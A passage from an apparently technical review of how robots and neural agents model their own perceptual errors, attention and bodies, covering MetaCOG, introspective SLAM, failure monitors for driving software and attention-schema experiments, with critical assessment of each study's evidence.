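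The evidence that MetaCOG makes detectors more robust is mixed. Between the simple dataset and the harder one, the accuracy of Faster R-CNN alone fell by 0.12, from 0.69 to 0.57. With MetaCOG, it fell by 0.16, from 0.76 to 0.60. MetaCOG improved accuracy on both datasets, but that accuracy didn't hold up any better on the harder one. The numbers are too imprecise to show that MetaCOG was less robust. The simulated detectors give better support for robustness, because MetaCOG's accuracy fell more slowly than the lesioned version's as detections became faultier. However, that experiment compared different detectors and didn't degrade the input to any one of them.

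Berke and colleagues also suggest using sudden changes in the learned error rates as a warning of distribution shift. If a robot's estimated rate of hallucinating umbrellas jumped from 0.05 to 0.5, the robot could stop and ask for help. They didn't test this, and the warning would come only after the robot had seen enough pictures to revise its estimate.

MetaCOG also receives the camera's exact path, whereas a real household robot has to estimate where it is. An error in that estimate would shift the lines of sight, so detections of a real umbrella might no longer meet at one point. The 200-pixel tolerance would absorb small errors, but the experimenters didn't measure how large an error the system could handle. They also removed all detections outside the five categories of object they had placed in the rooms, so MetaCOG never had to deal with a false report of, say, a dog.

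MetaCOG also has only two error rates per category, which don't vary with distance or lighting and don't capture which objects the detector confuses. If the detector labels a bowl as a plant, MetaCOG treats this as a missed bowl and a hallucinated plant, so it can't use the plant report as evidence of a bowl. Berke and colleagues noted in the MetaGen paper that the same approach could learn a full confusion matrix, but neither system does.

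The assumption that objects stay still is easier to relax, because engineers who track aircraft and vehicles have worked on a closely related problem for years. A radar tracker must follow moving objects despite missed detections and false alarms, called *clutter*. *Multiple Object Tracking in Unknown Backgrounds with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2017) describes a tracker that estimates its clutter rate and detection probability while it follows objects in video. *Multi-object Tracking with an Adaptive Generalized Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filter* (2020) uses one filter to estimate the error rates and a second that tracks the objects using those estimates. MetaCOG borrows some of its mathematics from this field. A system can therefore learn its error rates without assuming that objects stay still, as long as it has some model of how they move.

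Speed is another obstacle. With Faster R-CNN, MetaCOG took an average of 50 seconds per scene on a machine with 36 processors, or 2.5 seconds per picture. Most of that time goes into working out which detections could belong to which objects, so a cluttered room takes longer. Berke and colleagues didn't try to make the system fast, and they expect it could work with fewer guesses or skip some frames. They haven't shown how much these changes would reduce accuracy.

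The detectors are also old. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, RetinaNet from 2017 and DETR from 2020. If a newer detector makes fewer mistakes, the simulations suggest that MetaCOG has less to correct. A new detector in an unfamiliar environment might still make enough mistakes for a self-model to be useful, but that needs testing on real video.

### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods estimate how well a detector performs on new, unlabelled pictures, but don't correct its mistakes. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, alter each picture in several ways and measure how much the detector's boxes overlap across the copies. They report over 90% congruence between this score and standard measures that need labels. Unlike MetaCOG, the method works on single pictures and needs no camera path. But all the copies show the same scene from the same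 angle, so a detector that makes the same mistake about a coat stand in every copy will look reliable.

A typical object detector proposes many overlapping boxes and keeps only the most confident ones. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) also use the discarded boxes. They found that accuracy tends to be high when confident final boxes have many confident boxes around them. When a final box has low confidence, though, close agreement with the discarded boxes suggests that the detector keeps proposing boxes where there is no object.

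From these two signals, they predicted the mean average precision of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on new datasets. Their predictions were typically off by about 5 points for vehicles and under 4 for pedestrians, compared with about 7 and 6 for the best earlier methods. The prediction formula still comes from labelled datasets. It also gives only one score for a whole dataset, so a robot could use it to decide whether to trust its detector today, but not whether to believe a particular report of an umbrella.

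Other researchers do correct individual detections, but learn about the errors from labelled data. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) trained six detectors on simulated aerial pictures, each for a different kind of weather. They used each detector's training data to learn rules that flag its likely errors. On pictures with unfamiliar mixtures of weather, the system kept as many of the detectors' answers as it could while limiting how often one object received two conflicting labels. Across 15 test sets, its F1 score, which accounts for both false reports and misses, was on average 13.6% higher than the best single detector's. It also did far better than a simple majority vote.

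The advantage over voting disappeared in a later version with different detectors and stronger voting methods. Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, replaced the hand-chosen warning signs with a self-model that has access to the detectors' internal features. For each detector and category, it stores three typical patterns of these features from the training pictures. A small classifier then uses a new detection's distance from the stored patterns to estimate the probability that the detection is wrong. On clean data, this system's F1 score was within 0.005 of the best voting method's.

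It did help when the experimenters simulated an attack in which some of the detectors agreed on the same wrong label. With 90% of those labels flipped, the system's average F1 score was 0.42, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary vote. So a self-model can make a system more robust to one kind of fault without making it more accurate in normal conditions. But before the test began, the experimenters used the true labels to remove every detection that didn't match a real object, so the system only had to correct wrong labels and never had to reject false detections.

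## Does predicting perceptual errors make real robots more reliable?

In the few tests on real machines, robots that predicted their own perceptual errors failed less often in difficult conditions, but the best-studied system gained almost nothing on easy data. Researchers call the method *introspective perception*. An introspection function predicts errors from the current input, usually an image, so its prediction can change from frame to frame, whereas MetaCOG's error rates don't vary with the lighting.

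### From one warning per image to a distribution of errors

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version for a small drone that flew through a forest using one forward-facing camera. The drone's software estimated the distance to the trees and chose among 78 short flight paths. The introspection function received the image and the apparent motion between recent frames, and produced a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the software was to misjudge which paths were clear. When the score passed 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and shifted position without turning until the score fell.

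With this system, the drone flew over 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to intervene, considerably farther than without it. Some of that gain may come from the manoeuvres, which the experimenters designed around known weaknesses of the software. They didn't test a drone that made the same manoeuvres at random moments. They showed that the score picked out bad images better than the depth software's own uncertainty estimate. When they tried a much less accurate depth method, that method's uncertainty estimate was hardly better than chance at picking out bad images.

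*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) predicts which parts of an image a robot should distrust, which a single score can't show. It divides each image into small overlapping patches. For each patch, it predicts whether a stereo obstacle detector, which compares the pictures from two cameras, will report an obstacle that isn't there, miss a real one or be correct. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Discarding the 30% most uncertain predictions raised IVOA's accuracy from about 90% to over 96%.

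Rabiee and Biswas trained a separate function to predict the errors of each of two obstacle detectors, then compared the functions on the same scene. A reflection on the floor fooled both detectors, while a blank wall fooled only one. Each function correctly predicted its own detector's mistakes, which a general measure of image difficulty could not have done. But each function may still have learned only a list of visual causes of error, in which case it could miss a cause that was absent from its training data.

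The 2023 paper by Rabiee and Biswas turns this into a general method that predicts a distribution of errors:

estimate = truth + error, where error ~ φ(input)

Here φ is the distribution of errors that the algorithm makes on inputs like the current one. In practice, the function predicts a simplified version of this distribution. For depth, it gives the probabilities that the estimated distance is much too short, about right or much too long. Underestimating the distance creates a phantom obstacle, and overestimating it can cause a collision. For position tracking, the function predicts only the size of the error.

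This partly answers the objection that an error predictor is just a second detector. A robot can correct a wrong yes-or-no answer by reversing it. But if it knows only that a point in an image is probably ten pixels out of place, it can't correct the point, because it doesn't know where the point should be. It can only rely on that point less. Rabiee and Biswas also argue that predicting perceptual errors is easier than perception itself. For example, an image may be too dark for any software to estimate depth, but a small network can easily recognise that it is too dark.

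### Training without human labels

To train an introspection function, a robot needs many examples of its own errors, which it can get by comparing its usual sensors with a better one. For the obstacle detectors, Rabiee and Biswas mounted a Kinect depth camera on a wheeled robot and drove it for more than 1.4 km, collecting about 120,000 frames. Wherever the depth camera and the stereo detector disagreed about an obstacle, they counted the detector as wrong. The robot no longer needs the depth camera after training. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so outdoor training was possible only when there wasn't much sun. The training data may therefore lack some of the examples of glare that are most important for training the function.

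A robot can also check its earlier estimates against later ones. As it moves, it sees the same objects from more viewpoints, so its later estimate of where an object was is usually better than its first. The difference between the two approximates the first estimate's error. A slow but accurate program can provide a similar check by processing the recordings afterwards.

Neither method needs many examples of crashes, which are rare and expensive. Rabiee and Biswas point out that small errors are far more common and often have the same causes. A robot can misplace a few points on a moving shadow every minute without getting lost, as long as the rest of the scene is clear. Each of those errors is a training example, so the function learns that shadows are unreliable before the robot enters a scene that is mostly shadow.

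### How IV-SLAM estimates a robot's position

Visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) works out where a camera has been while building a 3D map of what it saw. A widely used program, ORB-SLAM, picks out distinctive points in each image, such as corners, and finds the same points in later images. It then searches for the camera positions and the map that best fit all these observations. To measure the fit, it calculates where each point on the map should appear in an image:

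reprojection error = observed position − predicted position

Standard visual SLAM assumes that these errors follow much the same distribution everywhere in the image. But the corner of a shadow may move, unlike the corner of a brick. ORB-SLAM discards points that are clearly inconsistent with the others, but this fails when most of the points are bad. If the sun is low, the robot's own shadow can fill much of the image. The shadow travels with the robot, so points on its edge stay almost still in the image, as if the robot had stopped. Because these points are consistent with each other, ORB-SLAM can keep them and discard the good ones.

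Rabiee and Biswas (2020), in *IV-SLAM*, added an introspection function to ORB-SLAM. For every pixel, the function predicts a cost c between 0 and 1, where a high cost means that a point found there is likely to be unreliable. The system uses these costs as follows:

1. Divide the image into cells and take fewer points from cells with high costs.
2. Match the points with the map as usual.
3. Limit the influence of large errors at points with high costs.
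4. Solve for the camera positions and the map.

The third step uses the *Huber loss*, a penalty that grows with the square of an error e up to a threshold k, and more slowly beyond it:

loss(e) = e² if |e| ≤ k, and 2k|e| − k² if |e| > k

The threshold shrinks as the predicted cost rises:

k = k_max × (1 − c)/(1 + c)

Suppose k_max is 9 and a point has an error of 10. If its cost is 0, its loss is 99. If its cost is 0.8, the threshold falls to 1 and the loss to 19, so the point has much less influence on the position estimate. A suspect point with an error below the threshold keeps its full influence, whereas inverse-variance weighting would reduce its influence regardless of its error.

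To make the training data, Rabiee and Biswas ran ORB-SLAM on recorded images, measured the reprojection errors and interpolated between the points to label each part of the image with an error value. They used lidar only to get a second estimate of the robot's route, and they discarded frames in which it clearly differed from ORB-SLAM's estimate. Without this check, the labels could be backwards. ORB-SLAM measures errors against its own estimate of the camera's position, so when points on a shadow dominate that estimate, they look accurate and the good points look wrong.

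Without being given a list of causes of error, the function learned to assign high costs to the robot's shadow, reflections, lens flare, pedestrians and fine textures such as asphalt.

### Results on easy and difficult routes

Rabiee and Biswas compared IV-SLAM with the original ORB-SLAM on two public datasets and two of their own. Translation error is the error in the robot's estimated movement over short stretches, given as a percentage of the distance travelled.

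| Test data | Translation error, ORB-SLAM | Translation error, IV-SLAM | Mean distance between failures, ORB-SLAM | Mean distance between failures, IV-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (car) | 0.77% | 0.77% | No failures | No failures |
| EuRoC (small drone) | 5.64% | 4.74% | One failure | One failure |
| Simulated car | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |
| Real wheeled robot | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |

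The KITTI data are easy, so there were almost no errors to correct. IV-SLAM had a lower translation error on five of the 11 sequences and a higher one on four, but the differences were all small.

Most of the improvement on EuRoC came from one difficult sequence, where the error fell from 14.86% to 7.85%. Without that sequence, the average error would be 4.72% for ORB-SLAM and 4.43% for IV-SLAM. IV-SLAM did worse on four of the 11 sequences, including one where the error rose from 1.49% to 1.78%. Adding IV-SLAM would therefore help little in good conditions.

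The real-robot results are the best evidence that introspection improves robustness. Rabiee and Biswas drove the robot more than 7 km around a university campus over a week, both indoors and outdoors. The error comparison is, if anything, biased against IV-SLAM, because Rabiee and Biswas could measure error only while a system was still tracking. ORB-SLAM lost tracking more often, which removed some of the hardest stretches from its average.

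But the number of failures must have been small. Even over the full 7 km, the two rates would give about 20 failures for ORB-SLAM and 11 for IV-SLAM, and the test routes covered only part of that distance. The simulated data cover more than 60 km and show the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Both sets of tests used new journeys in conditions like those in the function's training data, so they don't show how well it would work somewhere unfamiliar.

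On two of the simulated routes, IV-SLAM lost track more often than ORB-SLAM. Rabiee and Biswas attribute this to fast turns, which left few points visible in consecutive frames. IV-SLAM rejected the unreliable points on the asphalt and couldn't find enough others to replace them. ORB-SLAM used the bad points and kept tracking, with large errors. Both outcomes are bad, but losing track might be better for a robot that can stop safely, because the robot can detect that it is lost.

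The experiments don't show which part of IV-SLAM helped, because Rabiee and Biswas didn't test the choice of points separately from the change in the loss or run a version with fixed costs.

### Learned uncertainty in newer position trackers

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar control on a later system, *MAC-VO*. They trained a network to match points between images and to predict the uncertainty of each match, which the system converts into an uncertainty in 3D space. The system uses these uncertainties to choose points and to weight them. For the control, they removed both uses, so the system chose points at random and weighted them equally.

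| Use of predicted uncertainty | Error per frame, difficult simulated routes | Error per frame, easier simulated routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 cm | 5.2 cm |
| Choosing points only | 6.8 cm | 5.1 cm |
| Weighting points only | 1.9 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Both | 1.4 cm | 0.5 cm |

Weighting points helped much more than choosing them. The relative improvement was even larger on easier routes, so the gain is in accuracy as well as robustness. IV-SLAM had less room to improve on easy data because it started from ORB-SLAM, which already chooses its points carefully and rejects outliers.

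Cioffi and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?*, separated the benefit of better perception from the benefit of knowing how reliable that perception is. They replaced the matching method in ORB-SLAM3, a newer version of ORB-SLAM, with a learned network. In a second modified version, they also used the network's confidence to filter and weight the matches. They tested the original system and both modified versions on simulated sequences from TartanAir, which also supplied the network's training data, and on real footage from a racing drone.

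| | ORB-SLAM3 | With learned matching | With learned matching and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sequences completed, out of 15 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Average position error in simulation | Not available | 0.48 m | 0.34 m |
| Racing drone sequences completed, out of 10 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

In simulation, better matching was enough for the system to complete every sequence, and adding uncertainty only reduced the error. With the real drone, better matching let the system complete one sequence that had previously failed, and adding uncertainty let it complete five more. The drone often flew fast and close to a floor with little texture, so many matches were poor and the system needed a way to identify them. Two of the ten results cover only the first 76% and 84% of the footage, because missing frames made every version of ORB-SLAM3 lose track at those points.

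As with IV-SLAM, accuracy got worse on some sequences. The version without uncertainty could complete five drone sequences. Adding uncertainty reduced the position error in two of them and increased it in three. In one outdoor flight, the error rose from 0.31 to 0.78 metres.

These newer results support the use of reliability estimates, but not the need for a separate self-model. In both systems, the network that matches the points also estimates the uncertainty, so engineers can't simply add the estimate to an existing perception algorithm. *MAC-I²* (2026) extends the approach by predicting uncertainties for both a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, so that the system can rely on whichever is better at the time. Another extension, *Statistical Uncertainty Learning for Robust Visual-Inertial State Estimation* (2025), is closer to the older idea of learning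 from consistency. It estimates a landmark's uncertainty from how much its calculated position varies between viewpoints, and feeds that estimate back into tracking.

### Introspection compared with ensembles and dropout

When the perception algorithm is itself a neural network, an engineer could use an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout instead of an introspection function. Rabiee and Biswas compared the three for GA-Net, a network that estimates depth from stereo images. They used a simulated city for training and testing, and a simulated residential neighbourhood as an unfamiliar environment. Each method had to predict which pixels had a depth error of more than 1 metre.

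In the table, the F1 score combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of failures that were caught, and higher is better. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the actual errors, and lower is better.

| Method | F1, familiar city | F1, new neighbourhood | NLL, familiar city | NLL, new neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection function | 0.687 | 0.652 | −0.872 | −0.806 |
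| Ensemble of three networks | 0.720 | 0.720 | −0.818 | −0.770 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.626 | 0.672 | −0.785 | −0.750 |

The ensemble was best at sorting pixels into failures and successes, but the introspection function gave the best probabilities. A planner that weighs risks needs good probabilities, while a robot that only needs a warning of failures might do better with the ensemble.

In the unfamiliar environment, the introspection function's F1 score fell, while the ensemble's stayed the same and dropout's overtook it. The introspection function's lead on NLL also shrank. Rabiee and Biswas also tried an ensemble of three introspection functions, which improved the NLL very slightly but lowered the F1 score to 0.640. So learning from actual errors gave good probabilities but did not make the predictor especially robust to a change of scene.

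The researchers also had to calibrate the ensemble and dropout methods first, by adjusting one setting in each to fit the training data. Without this step, dropout predicted almost no failures, and the ensemble predicted almost none in the new neighbourhood.

The introspection function's clearest advantage is that it uses less time and memory. It took 17 milliseconds per image and 17 MB of memory, compared with 245 milliseconds and 222 MB for either alternative. But the robot still has to run GA-Net to get the depth estimates, whereas the ensemble's time already includes that step. If each of the ensemble's three networks takes about 82 milliseconds, GA-Net and the introspection function together take about 99 milliseconds, which is about two and a half times as fast as the ensemble. The comparison also used only three networks or samples, and using more would have required more computation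 but might have predicted errors better.

### Choosing a safer route

A robot can also use predicted errors to avoid places where its perception is likely to fail. Suppose the household robot can reach the kitchen in 60 seconds through a hallway with a glass door, or in 80 seconds another way. If it has a 10% chance of getting stuck at the glass and would need 300 seconds to recover, the hallway takes 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 seconds on average. The 80-second route is faster on average, but the robot can only work this out if it can estimate the risk.

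Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, gave a robot a map in which each connection between places has a travel time and a probability of failure. An introspection function first finds the parts of an image where the depth estimates are likely to be wrong. A second network then predicts whether those errors will make the robot collide, get stuck or do neither. This step is necessary because many perceptual errors are harmless. For example, misjudging the distance to the ceiling needn't stop a wheeled robot.

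The robot updates its estimate for each connection with Bayes' rule, using the logarithm of the odds of failure:

new log odds = log odds from the current images + old log odds − starting log odds

If the starting probability is 1% and the prediction from the images is 70%, the estimate rises to 70% after one visit. The robot can therefore start avoiding a place before it has failed there. But the formula treats each visit as independent evidence. If the same shiny wall leads to the same 70% prediction on a second visit, the estimate rises to 99.8%, although the robot has learned almost nothing new. A repeated false alarm could make the robot avoid a good route.

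Rabiee and colleagues compared their planner with one that counts the robot's past failures on each connection. They tested both in places that were not in the introspection function's training data.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with introspection | Completed by counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated car | 100 | 97% | 83% |

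The advantage makes sense because a planner that counts failures has to fail before it can learn. The differences on the real robot were only three and four tasks, so the simulation is stronger evidence. Caution also added very little time. On the simulated tasks that both completed, the introspective planner took about as long on average as a planner that knew the true failure probabilities.

To test whether introspection was necessary, Rabiee and colleagues trained another network to predict navigation failures directly from the images. It did about as well as the two-step system in a familiar simulated environment but much worse in a new one, probably because failures are rare, so a network trained only on failures learns what particular places look like instead of what causes failures. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two-step design, because the introspection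 function had also learned from a depth camera, which gave it far more examples of errors than the direct network had of failures.

### Predicting failures in self-driving software

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) asked whether a monitor needs access to the internals of the system it monitors. They studied LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around a car from its cameras, and VAD, which plans the car's path. For each, they trained monitors to predict failures from the network's internal features, from information available outside the network, or from both.

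Each monitor's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. LaneSegNet counted as failing when the lanes it had matched to real ones were off by more than half a metre on average. The monitor given internal features scored 0.780, and one given only the finished lane map scored 0.825. A monitor given both scored 0.811, which is not a clear difference from the lane map alone.

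For VAD, a failure was a planned path that deviated from the recorded one by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor using VAD's internal features scored 0.868, while one using the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. The second monitor has a built-in advantage because the definition of failure depends on the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depended on nearby vehicles and the edge of the road, which the second monitor had no information about. Adding internal features still brought no clear improvement.

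The monitors were useful for telling good frames from bad ones. The one that used LaneSegNet's lane map flagged a third of the frames, which had an average error of 0.65 metres, compared with 0.43 metres for the rest. But Advani and colleagues tested only the predictions, not whether a car that acted on them would drive more safely.

Their results also suggest a harder test for introspection functions, which use the raw image. The test would compare them with a simpler monitor that uses only an algorithm's outputs and might predict errors just as well. Daftry and colleagues' method predicted errors better than their depth software's own uncertainty estimate, but that estimate was a single number, not a trained monitor. Rabiee and Biswas could have trained a monitor on the number, spread and past errors of ORB-SLAM's matched points and compared it with IV-SLAM. Without that comparison, it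 isn't clear how much of IV-SLAM's improvement depends on processing the image a second time.

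## Does an agent cope better with noise or damage if it models its own attention or body?

In a very simple simulated game, an agent that models its own attention can follow a moving target through noise, while the same agent fails without the model. Robots with models of their own bodies have learned to walk again after losing part of a leg. These self-models only track where the agent's attention is or how its body is built. Unlike introspective perception, they don't predict perceptual errors, so any protection against noise or damage has to come from how the agent uses the information they provide.

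### The attention schema

To guide a hand to a cup, the brain must track where the arm is and predict how it will move when the muscles contract. Neuroscientists call the model it uses the *body schema*. This model leaves out most details, such as bones and tendons, and it can be wrong, as when some people who have lost an arm still feel it there.

Attention schema theory, which dates from 2011, applies the same idea to attention, the process by which a brain selects a few things for deeper processing. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) argue that the brain has to control attention, which is complex and variable, and that efficient control requires an internal model. They conclude that the brain almost certainly has such a model, which they call an "attention schema". The most doubtful step is the claim that control requires a model. Supporters of the theory cite Conant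 and Ashby's theorem about regulators, but its proof covers only the simplest optimal regulators.

According to the theory, the attention schema also explains why people believe they have subjective awareness. The engineering question depends on what kind of model the schema is, not on this claim. *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) counts the schema as a higher-order representation. When someone looks at an apple, the brain's model of the apple is first-order, and its model of attending to the apple is second-order. By the strict test, the schema is only a borderline case, because a model of attending to the apple doesn't have to describe the brain's representation of the apple, for example as sharp or unreliable.

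### Catching a ball in the noise

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested whether an attention schema helps an artificial agent. The agent sees a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. A one-pixel black ball appears in the top row and falls one row per step. It moves diagonally at first and then straight down, so the agent can't tell at the start where it will land. The agent has an attention window of 3 by 3 pixels. Outside this window, each pixel above the bottom row except the ball has a 50% chance of turning black at each step. The window starts over the ball, but after that the agent has to move the window itself. The agent also moves a paddle along the bottom row to catch the ball.

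A second grid serves as the attention schema. It is blank except for a black square that shows where the window is, and it contains no information about the ball. The agent, a small neural network, has to learn from rewards that vision is better inside the window.

The agent gains half a point for each step in which the window covers the ball and loses half a point for each step in which it doesn't, so a perfect game of 10 steps earns 5 points for tracking. After 150,000 practice games, agents with the schema averaged about 3.5 points, which means the window covered the ball in about 8.5 steps. Agents that never had the schema averaged about 0.4 points, or 5.4 steps. Agents that trained with the schema tracked the ball much worse when the experimenters blanked out the second grid.

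The schema is useful because it tracks the window's position, which the agent can learn to use to tell which pixels to trust. A black pixel inside the window can only be the ball, but about 40 pixels outside it are black by chance at any moment, so a black pixel there is hardly any evidence of the ball.

One objection is that the schema gave some agents information that the others lacked. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the first grid already contained this information, because the window appears as a clear patch in the noise. That is true in principle, but an agent without the schema has to find the patch, while the second grid shows the other agents exactly where it is. Wilterson and Graziano concede that a larger network or longer training might make the schema unnecessary. Their experiment also does not show whether an agent would develop a schema if nobody supplied one.

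### An agent that learns its own schema

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, changed the game to find out. Their agent also has a second grid with a black square, but the square doesn't automatically follow the attention window. The square starts in the same place as the window, and at each step the agent moves each of them separately, either down, down-left or down-right. No reward depends directly on the square's position. Piefke and colleagues also used a newer learning algorithm and removed the original agent's memory of earlier steps. In their version, the agent can earn up to 4 points for tracking the ball, earns 2 for catching it and loses 2 for missing it.

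The table shows the results when each pixel had a 50% chance of turning black. The last column follows from the catching rewards.

| Condition | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the square | 3.74 | 1.73 | 93% |
| Square always copies the window (hard-wired schema) | 3.73 | 1.77 | 94% |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 | 49% |
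| No square after training | −0.82 | −0.89 | 28% |
| No square during training | −0.39 | −0.84 | 29% |

The agent clearly relied on the square. Removing it after training is a harsh test, because the agent had never seen an empty second grid. Moving it at random is fairer, since the grid still looks familiar but the square is no longer where the agent put it. Even so, the tracking reward fell from 3.74 to 0.93. The last row is weaker evidence that the agent needed the square to learn. That agent had a similar amount of training, but its performance hadn't converged, so it might have improved with more.

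Piefke and colleagues tested whether the square contained information about attention by training separate networks to work out which of 64 positions the window was in. A network given only the square was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. It was still right 40% of the time when the square moved at random, because the square and the window start together and fall at the same speed. A network given only the noisy picture was right 60% of the time, and one given both was right 81% of the time.

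So the agent had learned to use the square as an attention schema that only roughly represented the window's position. An agent with the hard-wired schema, which copied the position exactly, earned practically the same rewards. A rough position was enough because the agent could get the rest of the information from the picture.

The square may also have helped simply as memory, since it stays where the agent puts it and the agent has no other record of where it has moved the window. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an explicit memory or a larger network might find the window more easily from what it sees. They also note that they restricted the spare resource to a single square with three possible moves. Because the square already looked and moved like an attention window, the agent had to learn to use this format but didn't have to invent it.

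### Why the schema helps most at intermediate noise

Piefke and colleagues also trained agents at other noise levels, with a 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% chance that each pixel would turn black. When the agents controlled the square, they played almost perfectly at every level. When the square moved at random, they lost the most reward at 50% noise and less at higher and lower levels.

The schema helps when the agent can't tell from the picture where its attention is. At 100% noise, everything outside the attention window is black, so the window is obvious. With no noise, the ball is the only black pixel in the falling area. A trained agent nearly always keeps its window on the ball, so the ball's position probably shows where the window is.

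At intermediate levels, a patch of noise can look like the window. When the window covers the ball, exactly one of its nine pixels is black. If p is the probability that a pixel turns black, a patch of pure noise has exactly one black pixel with probability

9 × p × (1 − p)⁸

This is 23% at a noise level of 25%, 1.8% at 50% and 0.01% at 75%. Piefke and colleagues also found that the square improved the networks' guesses about the window's column most at 25% noise. That fits the calculation, since such lookalikes are more common at 25% noise than at the other two levels.

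But the agents lost the most reward at 50% noise, not 25%, so the difficulty of finding the window explains the pattern only roughly. The experimenters trained only one agent per noise level, so differences between neighbouring levels could be due to chance variation in training.

These experiments show that a schema can help an agent learn to work in noise, which is not quite the same as robustness, because each agent trained in the same noise it later faced. A test of robustness would be to train agents at 25% noise, raise it to 50%, and see whether the agents with a schema lost less reward than those without one.

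### A schema inside a transformer

*Transformers*, the networks behind most current language models, use a different kind of attention. They don't move a window over a scene. For each part of the input, a transformer calculates scores that determine how much to draw on every other part. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, add a module that models these scores. It works as follows:

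1. Calculate the usual attention scores.
2. Compress them with a small encoder.
3. Replace the compressed version with the closest entries in a learned "codebook", which is a limited set of standard patterns.
4. Decode these entries into a reconstruction of the scores.
5. Add the reconstruction to the original scores, and use the sum to direct attention.

Training reduces the network's errors on both its main task and the reconstruction. Saxena and colleagues expect the codebook to make the network more tolerant of noise, because the module removes small disturbances when it replaces a pattern with a standard one.

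Saxena and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on corrupted ones. The module improved accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, but only marginally on corrupted versions of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. They describe the module as robust, but it also made the classifiers more accurate on clean pictures, so the better scores on corrupted pictures may simply reflect that general improvement. To show robustness, they would need to compare how much each classifier's accuracy fell from clean to corrupted pictures, rather than only its accuracy.

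When a deliberate attack altered each picture in a single step, the module's effect depended on the dataset. It made the CIFAR-10 classifier less accurate at every attack strength, but made a classifier of clothing pictures more accurate at every strength. On two other datasets, it improved accuracy against weak attacks and reduced accuracy against strong ones. When the attack built up over several steps, the module improved accuracy on all four datasets.

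It is also unclear whether modelling attention caused any of these gains. Saxena and colleagues compared their system with a plain transformer, which lacks both the module's extra layers and its codebook. A better control, like the lesioned version of MetaCOG, would keep the module but fix its codebook at random values. For now, the ASAC results are better evidence of higher accuracy than of robustness to noise.

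### Predicting other agents

A model of attention might also help an agent predict others. In Graziano and Webb's example, a person on safari who notices a lion paying close attention to them should get back in the car. According to the theory, people use the same mechanisms to model their own attention and other people's.

*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with teams of simulated agents that had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. It compared five ways of combining attention with a controller. In four of them, the controller was a network that carries information from one step to the next. In the design closest to attention schema theory, this network predicts the output of the agent's attention and can switch off individual attention scores.

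That design earned the highest rewards, even when the test environment differed from the training environment. But Liu and colleagues call its advantage marginal and their results preliminary. In the maze, the test randomized the starting position rather than making vision noisier. The researchers also measured only the teams' rewards, so the schema might have helped each agent control its own attention without helping it predict its teammates.

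Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested prediction more directly with a similar design. They recorded one network's attention scores while it classified pictures and shuffled half of the recordings. A second network then learned to tell the real recordings from the shuffled ones, a task in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

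| | Recorded network has a schema | Recorded network has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Judging network has a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Judging network has no schema | 70.6% | 52.8% |

A schema made a network somewhat better at judging another network's attention, but had a much larger effect on how easy the network's own attention was to judge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network learns to make its attention more regular when it has to predict it.

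The switching-off step is another possible explanation. The experimenters recorded the attention scores of the networks with a schema after this step had set some of them to zero, but recorded the ordinary scores for the other networks. Shuffling may be easier to spot in a pattern with many zeros. None of their experiments included a network that could switch off scores but didn't have to predict its own attention.

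Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together, with a penalty for choosing the same pixels at the same time. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. Having a schema made no significant difference to how well a network classified pictures by itself, so the main benefits in this study were social. None of the tasks involved noisy pictures or damaged networks.

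### Working out the shape of one's own body

Robots with body models provide more direct evidence about recovery from damage. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) explains that hand-built models take a lot of work and become less accurate as the robot wears out or breaks, which is one reason to have robots learn their models instead.

In 2006, roboticists at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that could work out its own shape. It had eight motorised joints and sensors that measured how far its body tilted. At first, it didn't know how its parts fitted together. It used the following procedure:

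1. Make a random movement and record the tilt.
2. Generate 15 candidate models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way.
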